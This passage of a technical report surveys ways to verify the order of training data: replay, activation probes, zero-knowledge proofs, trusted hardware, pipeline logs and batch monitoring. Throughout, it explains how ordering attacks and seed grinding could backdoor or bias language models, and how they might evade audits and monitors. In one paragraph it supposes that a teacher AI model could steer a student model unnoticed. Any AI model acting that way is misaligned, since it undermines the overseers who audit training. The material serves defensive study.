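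A match is good evidence only if the claimed order is random. If a trainer published an order that ran from hard text to easy text, almost any model would assign higher probability to the later text, so the claim would look right even if the trainer had used a different order. A reference model would remove some of this effect, but drawing the schedule from a seed that nobody could choose is better. A trainer might also fake a small correlation by briefly fine-tuning the model on sequences from the end of the claimed order. Kuditipudi and colleagues didn't test this because they were concerned about people hiding a match rather than faking one.

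They also found that order affects the text a model writes. They tested three versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had finished training on different shuffles of the same 50 billion tokens, about 1% of the pretraining data. Given 640 tokens written by one version, the test compared how probable the text was under that version and the other two. The median probability of such a large difference arising by chance was 0.0014, though results varied widely between trials. A verifier could use this method to compare a claimed order with alternatives, but would have to train a model on each one.

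### Recency in the model's activations

All the tests so far need someone to propose an order. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) studied a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and found a signal that might eventually work without a proposed order. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets, one after another. Each contained questions and answers about different famous people, whose names they had replaced with random strings so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew.

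They then asked the model new questions about these people and averaged its activations for each dataset. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay roughly on a straight line, in training order. A simple classifier trained on the activations could distinguish people in the first dataset from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people the classifier hadn't seen before. Neighbouring datasets were harder to tell apart. The effect also appeared in models from the Qwen2.5 family and when the model saw each training example only once.

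Training for 30 more epochs on all six datasets mixed together weakened the signal but didn't remove it. The classifier was still about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal for individual training examples was much weaker. When both stages covered the same people but asked different questions, a classifier could tell which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased this signal completely.

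To use this method, a verifier needs the model's weights and, to train the classifier, some examples whose place in training they already know. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest a way to do without the known examples. The direction that separated the fifth and sixth datasets also put the first four in order, so a verifier might fine-tune a model on two new datasets and use the direction that separates them to work out when it learned older material. They leave the question of whether this works for pretraining to future work.

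The method's results could be misleading. Training on one dataset for 15 epochs instead of five made that dataset look more recent, and training on an old dataset again moved it to the recent end and sometimes reversed the order of other datasets. The method might reveal that a trainer had saved a whole topic for the end of the run. But in a properly shuffled run, most topics appear in every segment, so a classifier would have little difference in recency to detect.

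## Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A verifier who replays part of a training run has to see the trainer's weights and data, which many companies treat as trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer show that every update followed the committed schedule without revealing anything else about the model or the data. A complete proof would rule out almost any ordering attack, but for the reference run it would take hundreds of times as much computation as the training itself. With secure hardware, a chip signs a report of which program it ran. This adds far less computation, but the verifier has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers with physical access to such chips have broken them.

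### What a proof of training covers

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, define verifiable training as certifying that the new weights came from running the declared procedure on the committed data with the agreed settings. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash of the starting weights, the Merkle root of the dataset and a description of the settings. For each update, a full proof then has to show five things:

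1. Every sequence in the batch belongs to the committed dataset.
2. The batch is the one that the schedule or seed gives for this step.
3. Running the model forwards and then backwards on the batch gives a certain gradient.
4. The optimiser turns the old weights, its running averages and this gradient into the new weights.
5. The new weights match a hash that the trainer publishes, and the next proof starts from the same hash.

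The fifth requirement links the updates into a chain. In the design by Akgül and colleagues, each hash covers the previous hash, the change in the weights, the learning rate, the step number and a commitment to the batch. A trainer who skipped or repeated an update would break the chain. But the chain only records the order the trainer used. To stop the trainer from choosing a harmful order, the proof also has to meet the second requirement, which some systems leave out.

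### Training as a set of equations

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the trainer stores 0.37 as, say, 370, and writes every calculation as equations that the numbers must satisfy. Suppose the trainer divided a by c and rounded the answer to b. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues check this with the equation

2a + c = 2cb + r

where the remainder r must be at least 0 and less than 2c. For 8 divided by 3, the left side is 19 and the right side is 18 + 1, so b is 3. Such details matter a good deal. When they rounded down instead of to the nearest number, the accuracy of three image classifiers fell by 10 to 11 percentage points.

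Checking each equation separately would take the verifier as long as repeating the training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes techniques that avoid this. The trainer commits to all the numbers in the calculation, including intermediate results. Most of the calculation is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum of 1,024 terms in ten short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the trainer answers with a small polynomial. Each round halves the number of terms, and at the end the verifier checks only one value against the commitment. A trainer with a wrong total could pass only through an extremely unlikely choice of random numbers. For functions that don't reduce to sums and products, such as exponentials, the trainer proves that each input and output appear together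 in a public table of correct pairs.

Whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on every machine, so it removes the rounding differences that complicate replay. But the proof matches the model exactly only if the trainer uses this arithmetic during training. In experiments by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, training this way lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.7 points on three sets of photographs.

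The verifier also depends on the proof software being correct. Xia and colleagues tested a public version of zkLLM, a system for proving what a language model computed from a given input. They found that it didn't tie the proof to the values of the weights, so a proof could still pass after someone changed them. The fault was in the code, not the mathematics, but a trainer could still exploit it.

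### ZKAUDIT

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZKAUDIT, the clearest example of a proof that covers data order. Public randomness sets the training order, and the trainer then proves each update in that order, one batch at a time. At the end, the trainer publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights. An auditor can later ask a question about the data or the model, such as whether the dataset contains a certain photograph, and the trainer proves the answer without revealing anything else.

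To prevent ordering attacks, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues have the trainer commit to using public random bits that don't exist yet. This should work because every batch must follow from those bits, but they support it only with a security argument and didn't run an attack. Public randomness is essential because the suggested alternative, the Merkle root of the data, allows seed grinding. The protocol also allows random starting weights without specifying how to draw them. A careful verifier would ask for those to come from the public random bits too.

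The ZKAUDIT paper states that the system doesn't protect against poisoned data. If someone adds harmful examples before the trainer commits to the dataset, the proof will correctly show that the model trained on them. The proof also starts from finished examples, so the verifier needs separate evidence that the trainer prepared the data properly. For a language model, that preparation would include splitting and packing the text.

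The measurements are for small models. Proving one update of MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, on a single image took between 47.5 seconds at the lowest precision and 328 seconds at the highest. The proof was about 9 KB, and checking it took 10 milliseconds. Among complete training runs that stayed within one point of normal accuracy, the cheapest to prove cost $282. For a recommender system trained on 900,000 film ratings, proving two training runs and comparing them cost $8,456. The paper's much lower headline figures of $10 and $108 are for answering an auditor's questions after training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expected that combining the repeated steps more efficiently would cut costs by a factor of ten or more, but they hadn't implemented it.

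### From image classifiers to language models

The first systems for proving training handled only simple models. VeriML (2021) proved randomly chosen updates of linear and shallow models. zkDL (Sun and colleagues, 2023) added an efficient way to prove the forward and backward passes through ReLU units, and could prove many parts of the calculation in parallel. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) combined the proofs of successive updates into one short proof, so the verifier's work no longer grew with every step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving a single update of VGG-11, an image classifier, still took about 15 minutes. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that neither zkDL nor Kaizen implemented softmax, a function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities and that language models use in every layer.

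*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented the first cryptographic proofs of fine-tuning for large language models. The system, later renamed VeriLoRA, covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving an update on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU, plus 156 to 554 seconds to prepare the commitments. Checking the proof took under four seconds.

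Their protocol proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the change to the weights, but not how the trainer sampled the batch for each update. A trainer could therefore pick the batches that best plant a backdoor and still produce a valid proof for every update. Adding a proof of sampling should be easy compared with the rest, since the verifier can use a public seed to derive the numbers of the sequences that belong in each batch, and then needs only a Merkle path for each sequence.

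### Public and hidden batches

Akgül and colleagues include this step in Verifiable Fine-Tuning, another system for LoRA. In its public mode, the seed and the step number determine which examples go into each batch. The verifier recomputes the list of examples for each batch and checks that they belong to the committed dataset. Any departure from the seeded order should make the proof fail. The researchers reported that proofs failed when they changed the learning rate or an optimiser setting, but they didn't report a test with a changed order.

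In the hidden mode, the trainer proves only that the examples in each batch come from the dataset and that each category, such as medical text, stays within a limit for the epoch. This protects privacy and adds about 6% to proving time, but it gives a dishonest trainer two ways to influence the order. First, a secret random number determines the hidden batches, and the design doesn't say that anyone other than the trainer helps to choose it. This allows seed grinding unless the verifier also contributes to the number, as in the two-party protocol by Shamsabadi and colleagues. Second, because the limits apply to whole epochs, a trainer could save all the medical text for the last few batches and still comply, if the secret number produced that order.

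Akgül and colleagues suggest alternating between the modes, for example by making every tenth epoch public. That would let outsiders check part of the run exactly. But as with replayed segments, the trainer shouldn't know in advance which epochs will be public. Revealing the seeds of randomly chosen epochs afterwards would be safer, provided the trainer had committed to all the seeds beforehand.

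The system also accepts any new weight within a narrow range around the exact result, because it approximates softmax and rounds numbers. An attacker might push every weight slightly in a useful direction at every step, much like the attacks that stay within a replay's tolerance. Nobody seems to have tested how much damage this could do.

### Proofs about the finished model

Some recent systems reduce the computation needed by proving something simpler than every training update. zkLLMPoT (short for "zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models") proves a finished model's test score and, despite its name, doesn't prove any training steps. The trainer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the trainer proves what score the model gets on it. Because the model is fixed first, the trainer can't adapt it to the test. Proving the main operations of a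 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens took 131 seconds, and this time doesn't depend on how long the model was trained.

Such a proof reveals nothing about the data order, and a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the audit. The proof could still detect some effects of an ordering attack. Liang and colleagues' method lets the auditor compare the model's loss on two groups, which might reveal the kind of bias that Ganesh and colleagues created with the last batches of an epoch. The auditor still couldn't tell whether the bias came from the order, the data or something else.

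*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a model to an approved dataset, such as a hospital's records, also without proving the individual updates. This addresses whether the trainer used the right data but doesn't show when it used each example, so a trainer could use approved data in any order.

### What the reference run would take

Xia and colleagues provide the most useful measurements for an estimate because they ran several systems themselves. Using VeriLoRA with a 7-billion-parameter model, they took 253 seconds to prove one update on 2,048 tokens on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Sequences in the reference run are twice as long, so each counts as two of these updates in the table. The training figure assumes six operations per weight per token and an A100 running at 40% of its maximum speed of 312 trillion operations per second.

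| Task | Calculation | Time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Prove one batch | 4,000 × 2 × 253 seconds | 23 days |
| Prove one segment | 1,000 batches | 64 years |
| Prove the whole run | 250 segments | 16,000 years |
| Train the model | 6 × 7 billion × 4.1 trillion operations | 44 years |

Proving the run would therefore take about 370 times as much computation as training it. To finish both in 30 days, the trainer would need around 530 GPUs for the training and 195,000 for the proof. Even proving one segment would take more computation than the whole training run.

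The verifier couldn't check the 2 billion separate proofs either. Xia and colleagues measured 39.7 seconds per proof, or about 2,500 years in total on one machine. At the 2.2 seconds that Liao and colleagues reported for a model of the same size, checking them would still take 140 years, over three times as long as the training on one GPU. The trainer would have to combine the proofs first, as Kaizen does. Akgül and colleagues combined 10,000 proofs into one in 8.7 minutes on four GPUs, and could check the final result in under a fifth of a second.

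The estimate for the proof is probably too low. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed, so the trainer can commit to them once and reuse the commitment. The reference run changes all 7 billion weights after every batch, so the trainer must make a new commitment each time and prove more gradient calculations. Proving time also grows faster than sequence length. Akgül and colleagues found that doubling the length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens increased proving time by a factor of 2.4.

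The 253 seconds reported for VeriLoRA may cover only one layer of the model. Xia and colleagues report that the update took 11,100 times as long with a proof as without one, which implies an ordinary update of 0.023 seconds. An A100 running at full speed would need about 0.09 seconds just for the forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues also measured 47.8 seconds to prove the forward pass through a single layer with zkLLM, which uses similar techniques. If the VeriLoRA figure is for one layer, a model with 32 layers would need about 510,000 GPU-years.

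Better proof systems could greatly reduce these figures. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, whose developer reports proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one newer GPU. That is about 20 times faster per token than zkLLM's published speed on a smaller model. Attestable's proofs cover only the use of a finished model, but if training proofs improved by the same factor, the 16,000 GPU-years would fall to 800. The proof would then take 18 times as much computation as the training.

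Until then, a trainer could commit to everything during the run and later prove a few batches chosen at random. Proving 100 batches would take 6.4 GPU-years, or 15% of the training computation. If an attacker had manipulated five of the 250,000 batches, the chance of catching any of them would be only 0.2%. Replay covers far more of the run for the same computation, so proofs are mainly useful for settling a dispute about a particular batch when the trainer can't reveal the data.

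Proofs also add little against an attacker who has tampered with the trainer's own storage, because a hash check in the data loader would reveal a swapped sequence with very little computation. The extra computation that proofs require is worthwhile only when the verifier doesn't trust the trainer.

### What a signed hardware report covers

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. When the program starts, the chip hashes its code and signs this hash, called the measurement, with a key that only genuine chips have. This process is called attestation. A verifier who has inspected the program can hash it and, if the result matches the measurement, conclude that the inspected program is the one running.

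The measurement covers only the code, so the program has to enforce the order of the data. It could take the committed seed, compute the schedule, check each sequence against its digest and pass the batches to the model in the right order. At the end, it could sign a statement containing the root of the schedule and the hash of the final weights. If the hardware is sound and the program has no bugs, that statement covers all 250,000 batches, without a proof or a replay.

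A GPU can provide a signed report too, but it mainly covers the GPU's identity, firmware and configuration. The training program runs on the main processor, which sends the GPU its data and instructions. A verifier therefore needs reports from both, and the connection between them must be encrypted. Otherwise, someone could replace a batch after the protected program had checked it. In a run on hundreds of GPUs, one unprotected machine could return gradients from the wrong data, so every machine that contributes to an update needs these protections.

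### What the host still controls

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish computational integrity, which means that the output came from running a certain program on a certain input, from data integrity, which means that the program received the right input. A TEE provides computational integrity, but the rest of the machine, called the host, still reads the files, handles the network and decides when the program runs.

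A digest check inside the TEE will detect if the host delivers the wrong sequence. The program must also check the signature on the beacon value, or the host could make up a value and so choose the seed. Restarts are harder to secure, because the host could make the model skip batches by restoring an old checkpoint and giving the program a later step number. The program can prevent this by signing the step number together with the weights and the optimiser's state. Because an older checkpoint would also have a valid signature, the program needs a record outside the host's control to confirm that it has the latest one.

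Akgül and colleagues ran the code that selects the batches inside an Intel or ARM trusted execution environment (TEE) but left the model's calculations outside. This added 3% to 6% to the running time. In their system, a zero-knowledge proof covers the calculations. Without it, the host could ignore the selected batch and train on another.

Another system has the trainer commit to intermediate results during fine-tuning and repeats randomly chosen parts inside trusted hardware. Xia and colleagues report that the system made training 11% to 36% slower. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it stored 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 examples. At that rate, the reference run would produce between 87 and 148 petabytes, so the trainer would have to check and delete the data as the run progressed. Like ordinary replay, the system could miss a short attack because it checks only a sample.

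### Broken hardware

Peng and colleagues rate the overhead of TEEs as low, but note that users have to trust the hardware vendor and the platform. Namazi and colleagues add that TEEs remain vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from effects such as timing or memory use. The most serious danger for data order is that an attacker learns the key that signs the reports, because they could then run any program, with the data in any order, and sign a report that the approved program had run.

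In 2018, the Foreshadow attack used a flaw in Intel processors to extract signing keys from Intel's SGX environment. Intel fixed that flaw with updates. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack recovered signing keys from newer, fully updated servers, using equipment that cost under $1,000 to record the traffic between the processor and its memory. The stolen keys also undermined NVIDIA's protection for GPUs, because it relies on a protected processor to certify the rest of the machine.

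An attack on the memory connection requires physical access, which is hard to get for an outsider who has broken into a company's storage over the network, but a trainer who owns the data centre already has it. Attested hardware is therefore a reasonable defence against a tampered data loader or a careless cloud provider, but it provides much weaker evidence when the company itself wants to deceive its verifier. Locked cabinets, cameras and inspections would make tampering harder, though the verifier would then have to trust those as well.

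A verifier could also use their own hardware. Xia and colleagues describe a proposal for verifying large training runs by observing the traffic between machines, either with a physical tap or with a network card that can attest to its software. If the device recorded a hash of every batch as it passed, the verifier wouldn't have to rely on the trainer's processors for evidence of the order. According to the proposal, building taps fast enough for these networks is an unsolved problem, and Xia and colleagues know of no published design that commits to training data as it crosses the network.

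## Auditing the code, storage and logs that deliver the data

Replay and proofs help a verifier who doesn't trust the trainer. But often the trainer is the victim of an employee, supplier or intruder who has tampered with the software and storage that deliver the data. The trainer can then look for the attack in the pipeline, which takes far less computation than examining the model.

### The path of a batch

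In the reference run, the sequences sit in thousands of shards in a storage system. The loader lists the shards and often copies them to a cache near the GPUs. A sampler picks the sequence numbers for the next batch. Worker processes fetch those sequences and put finished batches in a prefetch queue so the GPUs don't have to wait.

| Point | Who could change the order there | Record that would show it |
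|---|---|---|
| Storage | Administrators, the cloud provider, anyone with stolen credentials | Digest of each sequence after reading |
| Shard listing | Anyone who can rename files or edit the list | Signed list of shards and their digests, in order |
| Cache | Operators of the cache servers | Digest of each sequence after it leaves the cache |
| Sampler | Anyone who can change the loader's code, settings or seed | Code version, seed and the numbers chosen at each step |
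| Workers | Authors of the loading library, anyone who can slow down reads | Step number and digest of each finished batch |
| Prefetch queue | Any code running in the same program | Digest of each batch as it leaves the queue |
| Accelerator | Anyone who can change the training loop | Digest computed in the accelerator's memory |

Some of these people could change the order without touching any code. Many storage systems list files alphabetically, so if the loader reads shards in that order, renaming a file moves its contents to another part of the run. If the loader takes whichever example is ready first, someone can delay certain examples by slowing down their reads. Nobody seems to have tried either as an attack. A full shuffle of numbered sequences prevents reordering by renaming, and a loader that waits for the right sequence prevents reordering by slow reads.

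A trainer may not be able to collect all these records. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) describes development pipelines spread over many separate infrastructures, large parts of which defenders often can't see into. The record at the accelerator matters most because it reflects every earlier change. The other records help locate the problem. If the sampler's log matches the schedule but the accelerator's log doesn't, something between them changed the order.

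### Recording the batch where the model uses it

A sampler's log records only which sequences the sampler requested. If an attacker swapped the batch afterwards, as in the main attack by Shumailov and colleagues, the log would still match the schedule even though the model trained on sorted data.

Even a check on the machine's main processor (CPU) may come too early, because NVIDIA's GPUDirect can move data from storage to GPU memory without passing through the CPU. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a tool that hashes data on the GPU as it arrives. The tool authenticated datasets up to 180 times as fast as a CPU baseline.

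Sentry checks that each example is genuine. Gan and Ghodsi designed it to work with shuffled data from several providers, so every example has its own digest, and Sentry accepts genuine examples in any order. It would therefore miss an ordering attack. To detect one, the trainer would have to combine the digests for each batch, add the step number and compare the result with the schedule.

One of Sentry's hash functions, the lattice hash, suits this well. It adds up the digests of the items in a set, so the result doesn't depend on their order, and adding the hashes of two separate sets gives the hash of the combined set. Each machine in the reference run could hash its own share of the 4,000 sequences, and the total would identify the batch regardless of which machine received which sequence. A single lattice hash of the whole dataset would be the same for every schedule, so it couldn't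 reveal a change in order.

The trainer can then chain the records together. If bₜ is the digest of the batch at step t, the record for that step is

rₜ = H(rₜ₋₁ ∘ t ∘ bₜ)

Changing or removing one log entry changes all the later ones. With 32-byte hashes and an 8-byte step number, each entry takes 72 bytes, and the log for the whole run takes 18 MB. After a crash, the trainer would add an entry with the hash of the restored checkpoint, so that a verifier can tell an honest repeat from an extra batch.

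A hash chain alone doesn't stop someone who controls the log from rewriting it, because they can recompute all 250,000 hashes in about a second, so another party needs to hold a copy. A 30-day reference run would process a batch about every ten seconds, slowly enough for the trainer to send out each record immediately. If the trainer sent only the latest hash once an hour, an attacker could rewrite the records of up to 350 batches before anyone else had a copy, and most of the published backdoors needed only three to five batches.

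The digest should also cover the loss mask, which marks the tokens that don't count towards the loss. Otherwise, an attacker could make the model ignore chosen sequences in a correctly logged batch. A malicious training loop could still hash one batch and train on another, and detecting this requires replay or attested hardware.

### Whether anyone can change only the order

These precautions would matter less if everyone who could reorder the data could also alter it. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised this objection in *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data*, a 2023 blog post about the paper by Shumailov and colleagues. He compared the attacker to a scientist who picks which data to publish and might just as well invent an experiment.

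A commenter disagreed and gave several examples. Someone could propose a code change labelled "make training more reproducible" that sets a fixed seed. An attacker who shares a cloud machine with the trainer might interfere with the random number generator. An attacker could also target a web crawler by rearranging the links on a page or overloading a server. Another commenter imagined someone changing the order in which a crawler reads Wikipedia. The trainer's checks for missing and extra pages would both pass.

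Gelman is right about much of the pipeline, because someone who controls the disk or the cache can deliver altered text as easily as reordered text. If the trainer checks every sequence against its digest, the check catches altered text but not reordered text. Without such checks, altering the data is the better attack, since researchers have backdoored large language models with altered data but not with order alone.

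The seed example does involve influence over order alone, but seed grinding on the reference run could do little more than place four or five sequences near the end. The commenter overestimated this influence in thinking that such a change could ruin training or plant a backdoor. This limit fits a general rule from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues that control over one component usually gives weaker control over the whole.

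The crawling examples are less convincing. Crawl order matters only if it survives until training, and a full shuffle removes it, though a small shuffle buffer mostly doesn't. Interfering with a crawler also tends to change what it collects, since pages go missing when a server is overloaded. Guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) and five partner agencies describes how someone who knows when Wikipedia will take its next snapshot can edit pages just before it. By one estimate, this could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. In this case, influence over timing gives influence over content, as Gelman would expect.

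With a committed schedule and a digest per batch, an auditor can find a changed order by comparing two small files. The commenter thought such a change would be nearly impossible to find afterwards, even with extremely detailed logs, which is true of logs that leave out the contents of each batch.

Some attackers, mainly those who can edit a data loader's settings, can change only the order of the data. For most others, reordering becomes attractive only once the trainer has made the data hard to alter.

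### Signatures and provenance records

Software developers have several ways to show where a program came from and who approved it. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) reviews those that could apply to machine learning. None was designed to record the order of training examples.

| Control | What it establishes | What it shows about data order |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore signature | Who signed a file, and that it hasn't changed since | Nothing, unless the file contains the schedule |
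| OpenSSF Model Signing | That a model is the one its publisher signed | Nothing |
| SLSA build provenance | The source, settings and dependencies behind a software package | Which loader code went into the package, but not how it ran |
| in-toto | Who carried out each step of a pipeline, and in what sequence | The order of steps such as filtering and training, but not of examples |
| C2PA record | The origin and edits of a piece of data | Nothing |
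| Bill of materials | Which datasets, models and software a system contains | Nothing |
| Experiment tracker | Settings and results of a run | Often the seed, but usually without a signature |

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns that a signed build record may prove how a program was built, but not that the program is safe or meets its requirements. A signed loader can still contain code that sorts the data by loss.

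Some of these formats could carry evidence of data order with little extra work. An in-toto statement lists files and their digests. A trainer could include the schedule's Merkle root, the seed, the last hash in the batch log and the final checkpoint, then sign the statement through Sigstore, which also records signatures in a public log. In their conclusion, Shumailov and colleagues asked that developers be able to show the provenance of the randomness that selects their batches, and a signed statement like this would come close to meeting that request.

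Spoczynski and colleagues built Atlas, a system that produces a signed record every time a pipeline transforms data or a model. They tried it on the fine-tuning of two language models. Atlas is designed to detect pipeline stages that are skipped or run in the wrong order, but none of its seven design requirements covers the order of batches within training.

It's best to create such records during the run, because a batch order guessed afterwards would be worthless as evidence. Akgül and colleagues mention a tool, MLflow2PROV, that extracts these records from common experiment software with little extra effort. They also describe using AI models to fill in missing records later, but warn that the models may produce false records.

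### A compromised training library

On April 30, 2026, someone published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a widely used library that manages training loops. OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), which reproduces the developers' advisory, identifies them as 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 and reports that they contained code that appeared to harvest credentials. *PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 / 2.6.3 Compromised on PyPI* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the code ran whenever a program imported the library. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) attributes the attack to a compromised publisher account, but the developers were still investigating the cause when they last updated their advisory on May 12.

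There is no sign that this code changed anyone's data order, but it could have. Code that runs inside the training program can replace the sampler in memory, much as RNGGUARD replaces random functions to protect them. It could also falsify any log that the program writes. Recording digests in a separate program with its own dependencies would be safer, but that program would need access to the accelerator's memory.

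A trainer who accepted only the package whose hash matched version 2.6.1 would have avoided the malicious code. A signature check might not have helped, because an attacker with the publisher's account may also be able to sign as the publisher. Build provenance could have exposed a package that didn't match the public source code, unless the attacker had also compromised the build system.

The stolen credentials are a second danger. The developers told users to replace their API keys, access tokens and SSH keys, any of which might give access to a company's storage or code repository. A thief could use them to rename shards or change a seed weeks after the company had removed the bad package.

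### Reviewing changes and dividing control

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) point out in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that developers routinely verify model weights and programs but protect configuration files much less. They studied deployed models, where a harmless-looking script and a matching configuration file together changed what users saw. A data loader's settings often sit in similar text files, so the same weakness could affect training.

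A trainer can require a second person to approve any change to the seed, sampler, batch size, shuffle buffer, number of workers, shard list or version of the loading library. But a reviewer can't tell whether a new seed of 56789 is harmful by looking at it, so it's more useful to ask where it came from. If seeds must come from a public beacon, the reviewer can check the new seed against the beacon and reject it if it doesn't match.

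An automatic test would help with less obvious changes. Before accepting new loader code, the trainer can generate the schedule with both the old and new versions and compare the results. For the reference run, this might take under a minute on one processor core. If a change described as a speed improvement alters the schedule, the reviewer knows to look closer. The test would miss code that behaves differently in the real run, so it doesn't replace the batch log.

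Reviews also don't stop people from editing files directly on the training machines. Insiders are a realistic threat. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance.

Splitting control between two teams limits what one such person can do. One team can hold the data and its numbering while another holds the schedule, and neither team can change the other's files. The data team must still fix the numbering before anyone draws the seed.

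LeDoux recommends a similar separation for a different reason. Some developers use one AI model, the teacher, to choose or write training data for another, the student, and reward the teacher when the student does well. LeDoux argues that the teacher could drift towards a data order that steers the student in ways nobody intended or noticed, so an independent process should randomise it. The experiments didn't include a teacher model, so this risk is speculative, but using a separate program to shuffle the data is an easy precaution.

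### Watching the batches during training

A commenter on Gelman's blog asked whether a trainer wouldn't notice accuracy varying strangely from batch to batch, and suggested tracking basic statistics such as the average pixel value. This should work against some of the published attacks.

| Attack | Signal that should reveal it |
|---|---|
| Sorting examples by loss | Very uneven batch losses |
| Filling each batch with one class | Class mix |
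| Sorting whole batches by loss | Correlation between the losses of successive batches |
| Skewing the last batches of an epoch to create bias | Mix of labels and groups |
| Planting a backdoor with gradient-matched batches | Probably none |
| Choosing a seed that places a few sequences | None |

Sorting examples by loss would be easy to detect in the reference run, because average loss normally varies little between its large batches. If the losses of single sequences followed a normal distribution, a batch drawn from the top 1% would have an average loss about 170 standard deviations above that of a typical batch.

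When an attacker sorts only whole batches, each batch looks normal and the pattern appears between batches. In a fair order, the correlation between the losses of neighbouring batches, measured over 1,000 batches, should usually stay within 0.06 of zero after the trainer subtracts the gradual fall in loss. Sorting from low to high pushes the correlation towards 1. The two policies that alternate between low and high losses push it towards −1, so an alarm triggered only by positive correlation would miss them. The signal would be weaker if the attacker sorted by the losses of a surrogate model.

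Backdoor batches are much harder to spot. The batch an attacker picks from 300 random ones may look ordinary by every measure except how closely it matches a gradient that only the attacker knows. Even if it were among the most unusual 1 in 300 by some measure the trainer was watching, an alarm set at that level would also go off about 830 times in an honest reference run.

Accuracy on the training data can be misleading. When Shumailov and colleagues reshuffled the AGNews texts, three of the four attacked models trained with batches of 32 scored between 94% and 99% on the training data but only 57% to 66% on the test data. Trainers also need to monitor the loss on held-out data.

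LeDoux found that statistics within each batch looked normal even when the order strongly affected learning. Several other measures differed between orders, including the correlation between the gradients of successive batches and some measures of how the Adam optimiser behaved. These measurements came from one run per order, and nobody knows how often they would cause false alarms. An order that speeds up learning would improve all the usual metrics, so a trainer might see no reason to investigate.

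Nobody appears to have tested live monitoring against an ordering attack. The closest thing to a practical test is Marin's training run, where a shift in the training loss led the team to suspect a problem with its data shuffle.

Data orders meant to improve training, such as those of Dai and colleagues, would cause false alarms, and so would a planned change in the mix of sources. An alarm therefore has to compare each batch with what the plan predicts for that step. If the plan calls for 20% computer code, a random batch would contain 800 code sequences on average, with a standard deviation of 25. An alarm that goes off when the count differs from 800 by more than 126 would do so falsely in about 13% of honest runs.

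If the trainer has a complete schedule, comparing digests is simpler and needs no such margin. The same statistics are then more useful before training starts, when a verifier can compute the source mix of all 250,000 planned batches and look for trends or skewed stretches. This would expose a trainer who had written a biased order into the schedule and meant to follow it exactly.

### What official guidance asks for

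The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the joint guidance that also describes the Wikipedia attack, gives the most detailed official advice on training data. The NSA and its partners ask organisations to hash and sign their datasets, log the path that data takes through an AI system, and keep a signed, append-only ledger of changes. They also want developers to check the database's certificate when a training run accesses it, and to stop training and audit the database if the check fails.

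An ordering attack could pass all of these checks, because the data itself hasn't changed. The guidance mentions order only when it advises sites such as Wikipedia to randomise the order of their snapshots, which makes it harder to time a malicious edit. It includes no advice on recording or verifying the order of training. It could be read more broadly, because a footnote defines data integrity partly by whether data follows the rules about "its relationship with other data". A trainer could treat a committed schedule as such a rule and include a digest of each batch when logging the data's path.

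Guidance on AI supply chains by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), written with agencies from seven other countries and updated in March 2026, recommends checksums, signatures, provenance tracking, bills of materials and software scanning. It also suggests training several models on different data and comparing them. The guidance doesn't mention training order. Comparing models might expose an ordering attack on one of them, but probably not if every run used the same compromised loader.

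The Australian Cyber Security Centre also encourages developers to release a model's components with build instructions, so that users can recreate the model and compare checksums. The recommendation does not mention data order, but a trained neural network's checksums will match only if the instructions include the complete data schedule and the user's hardware rounds every calculation in the same way.
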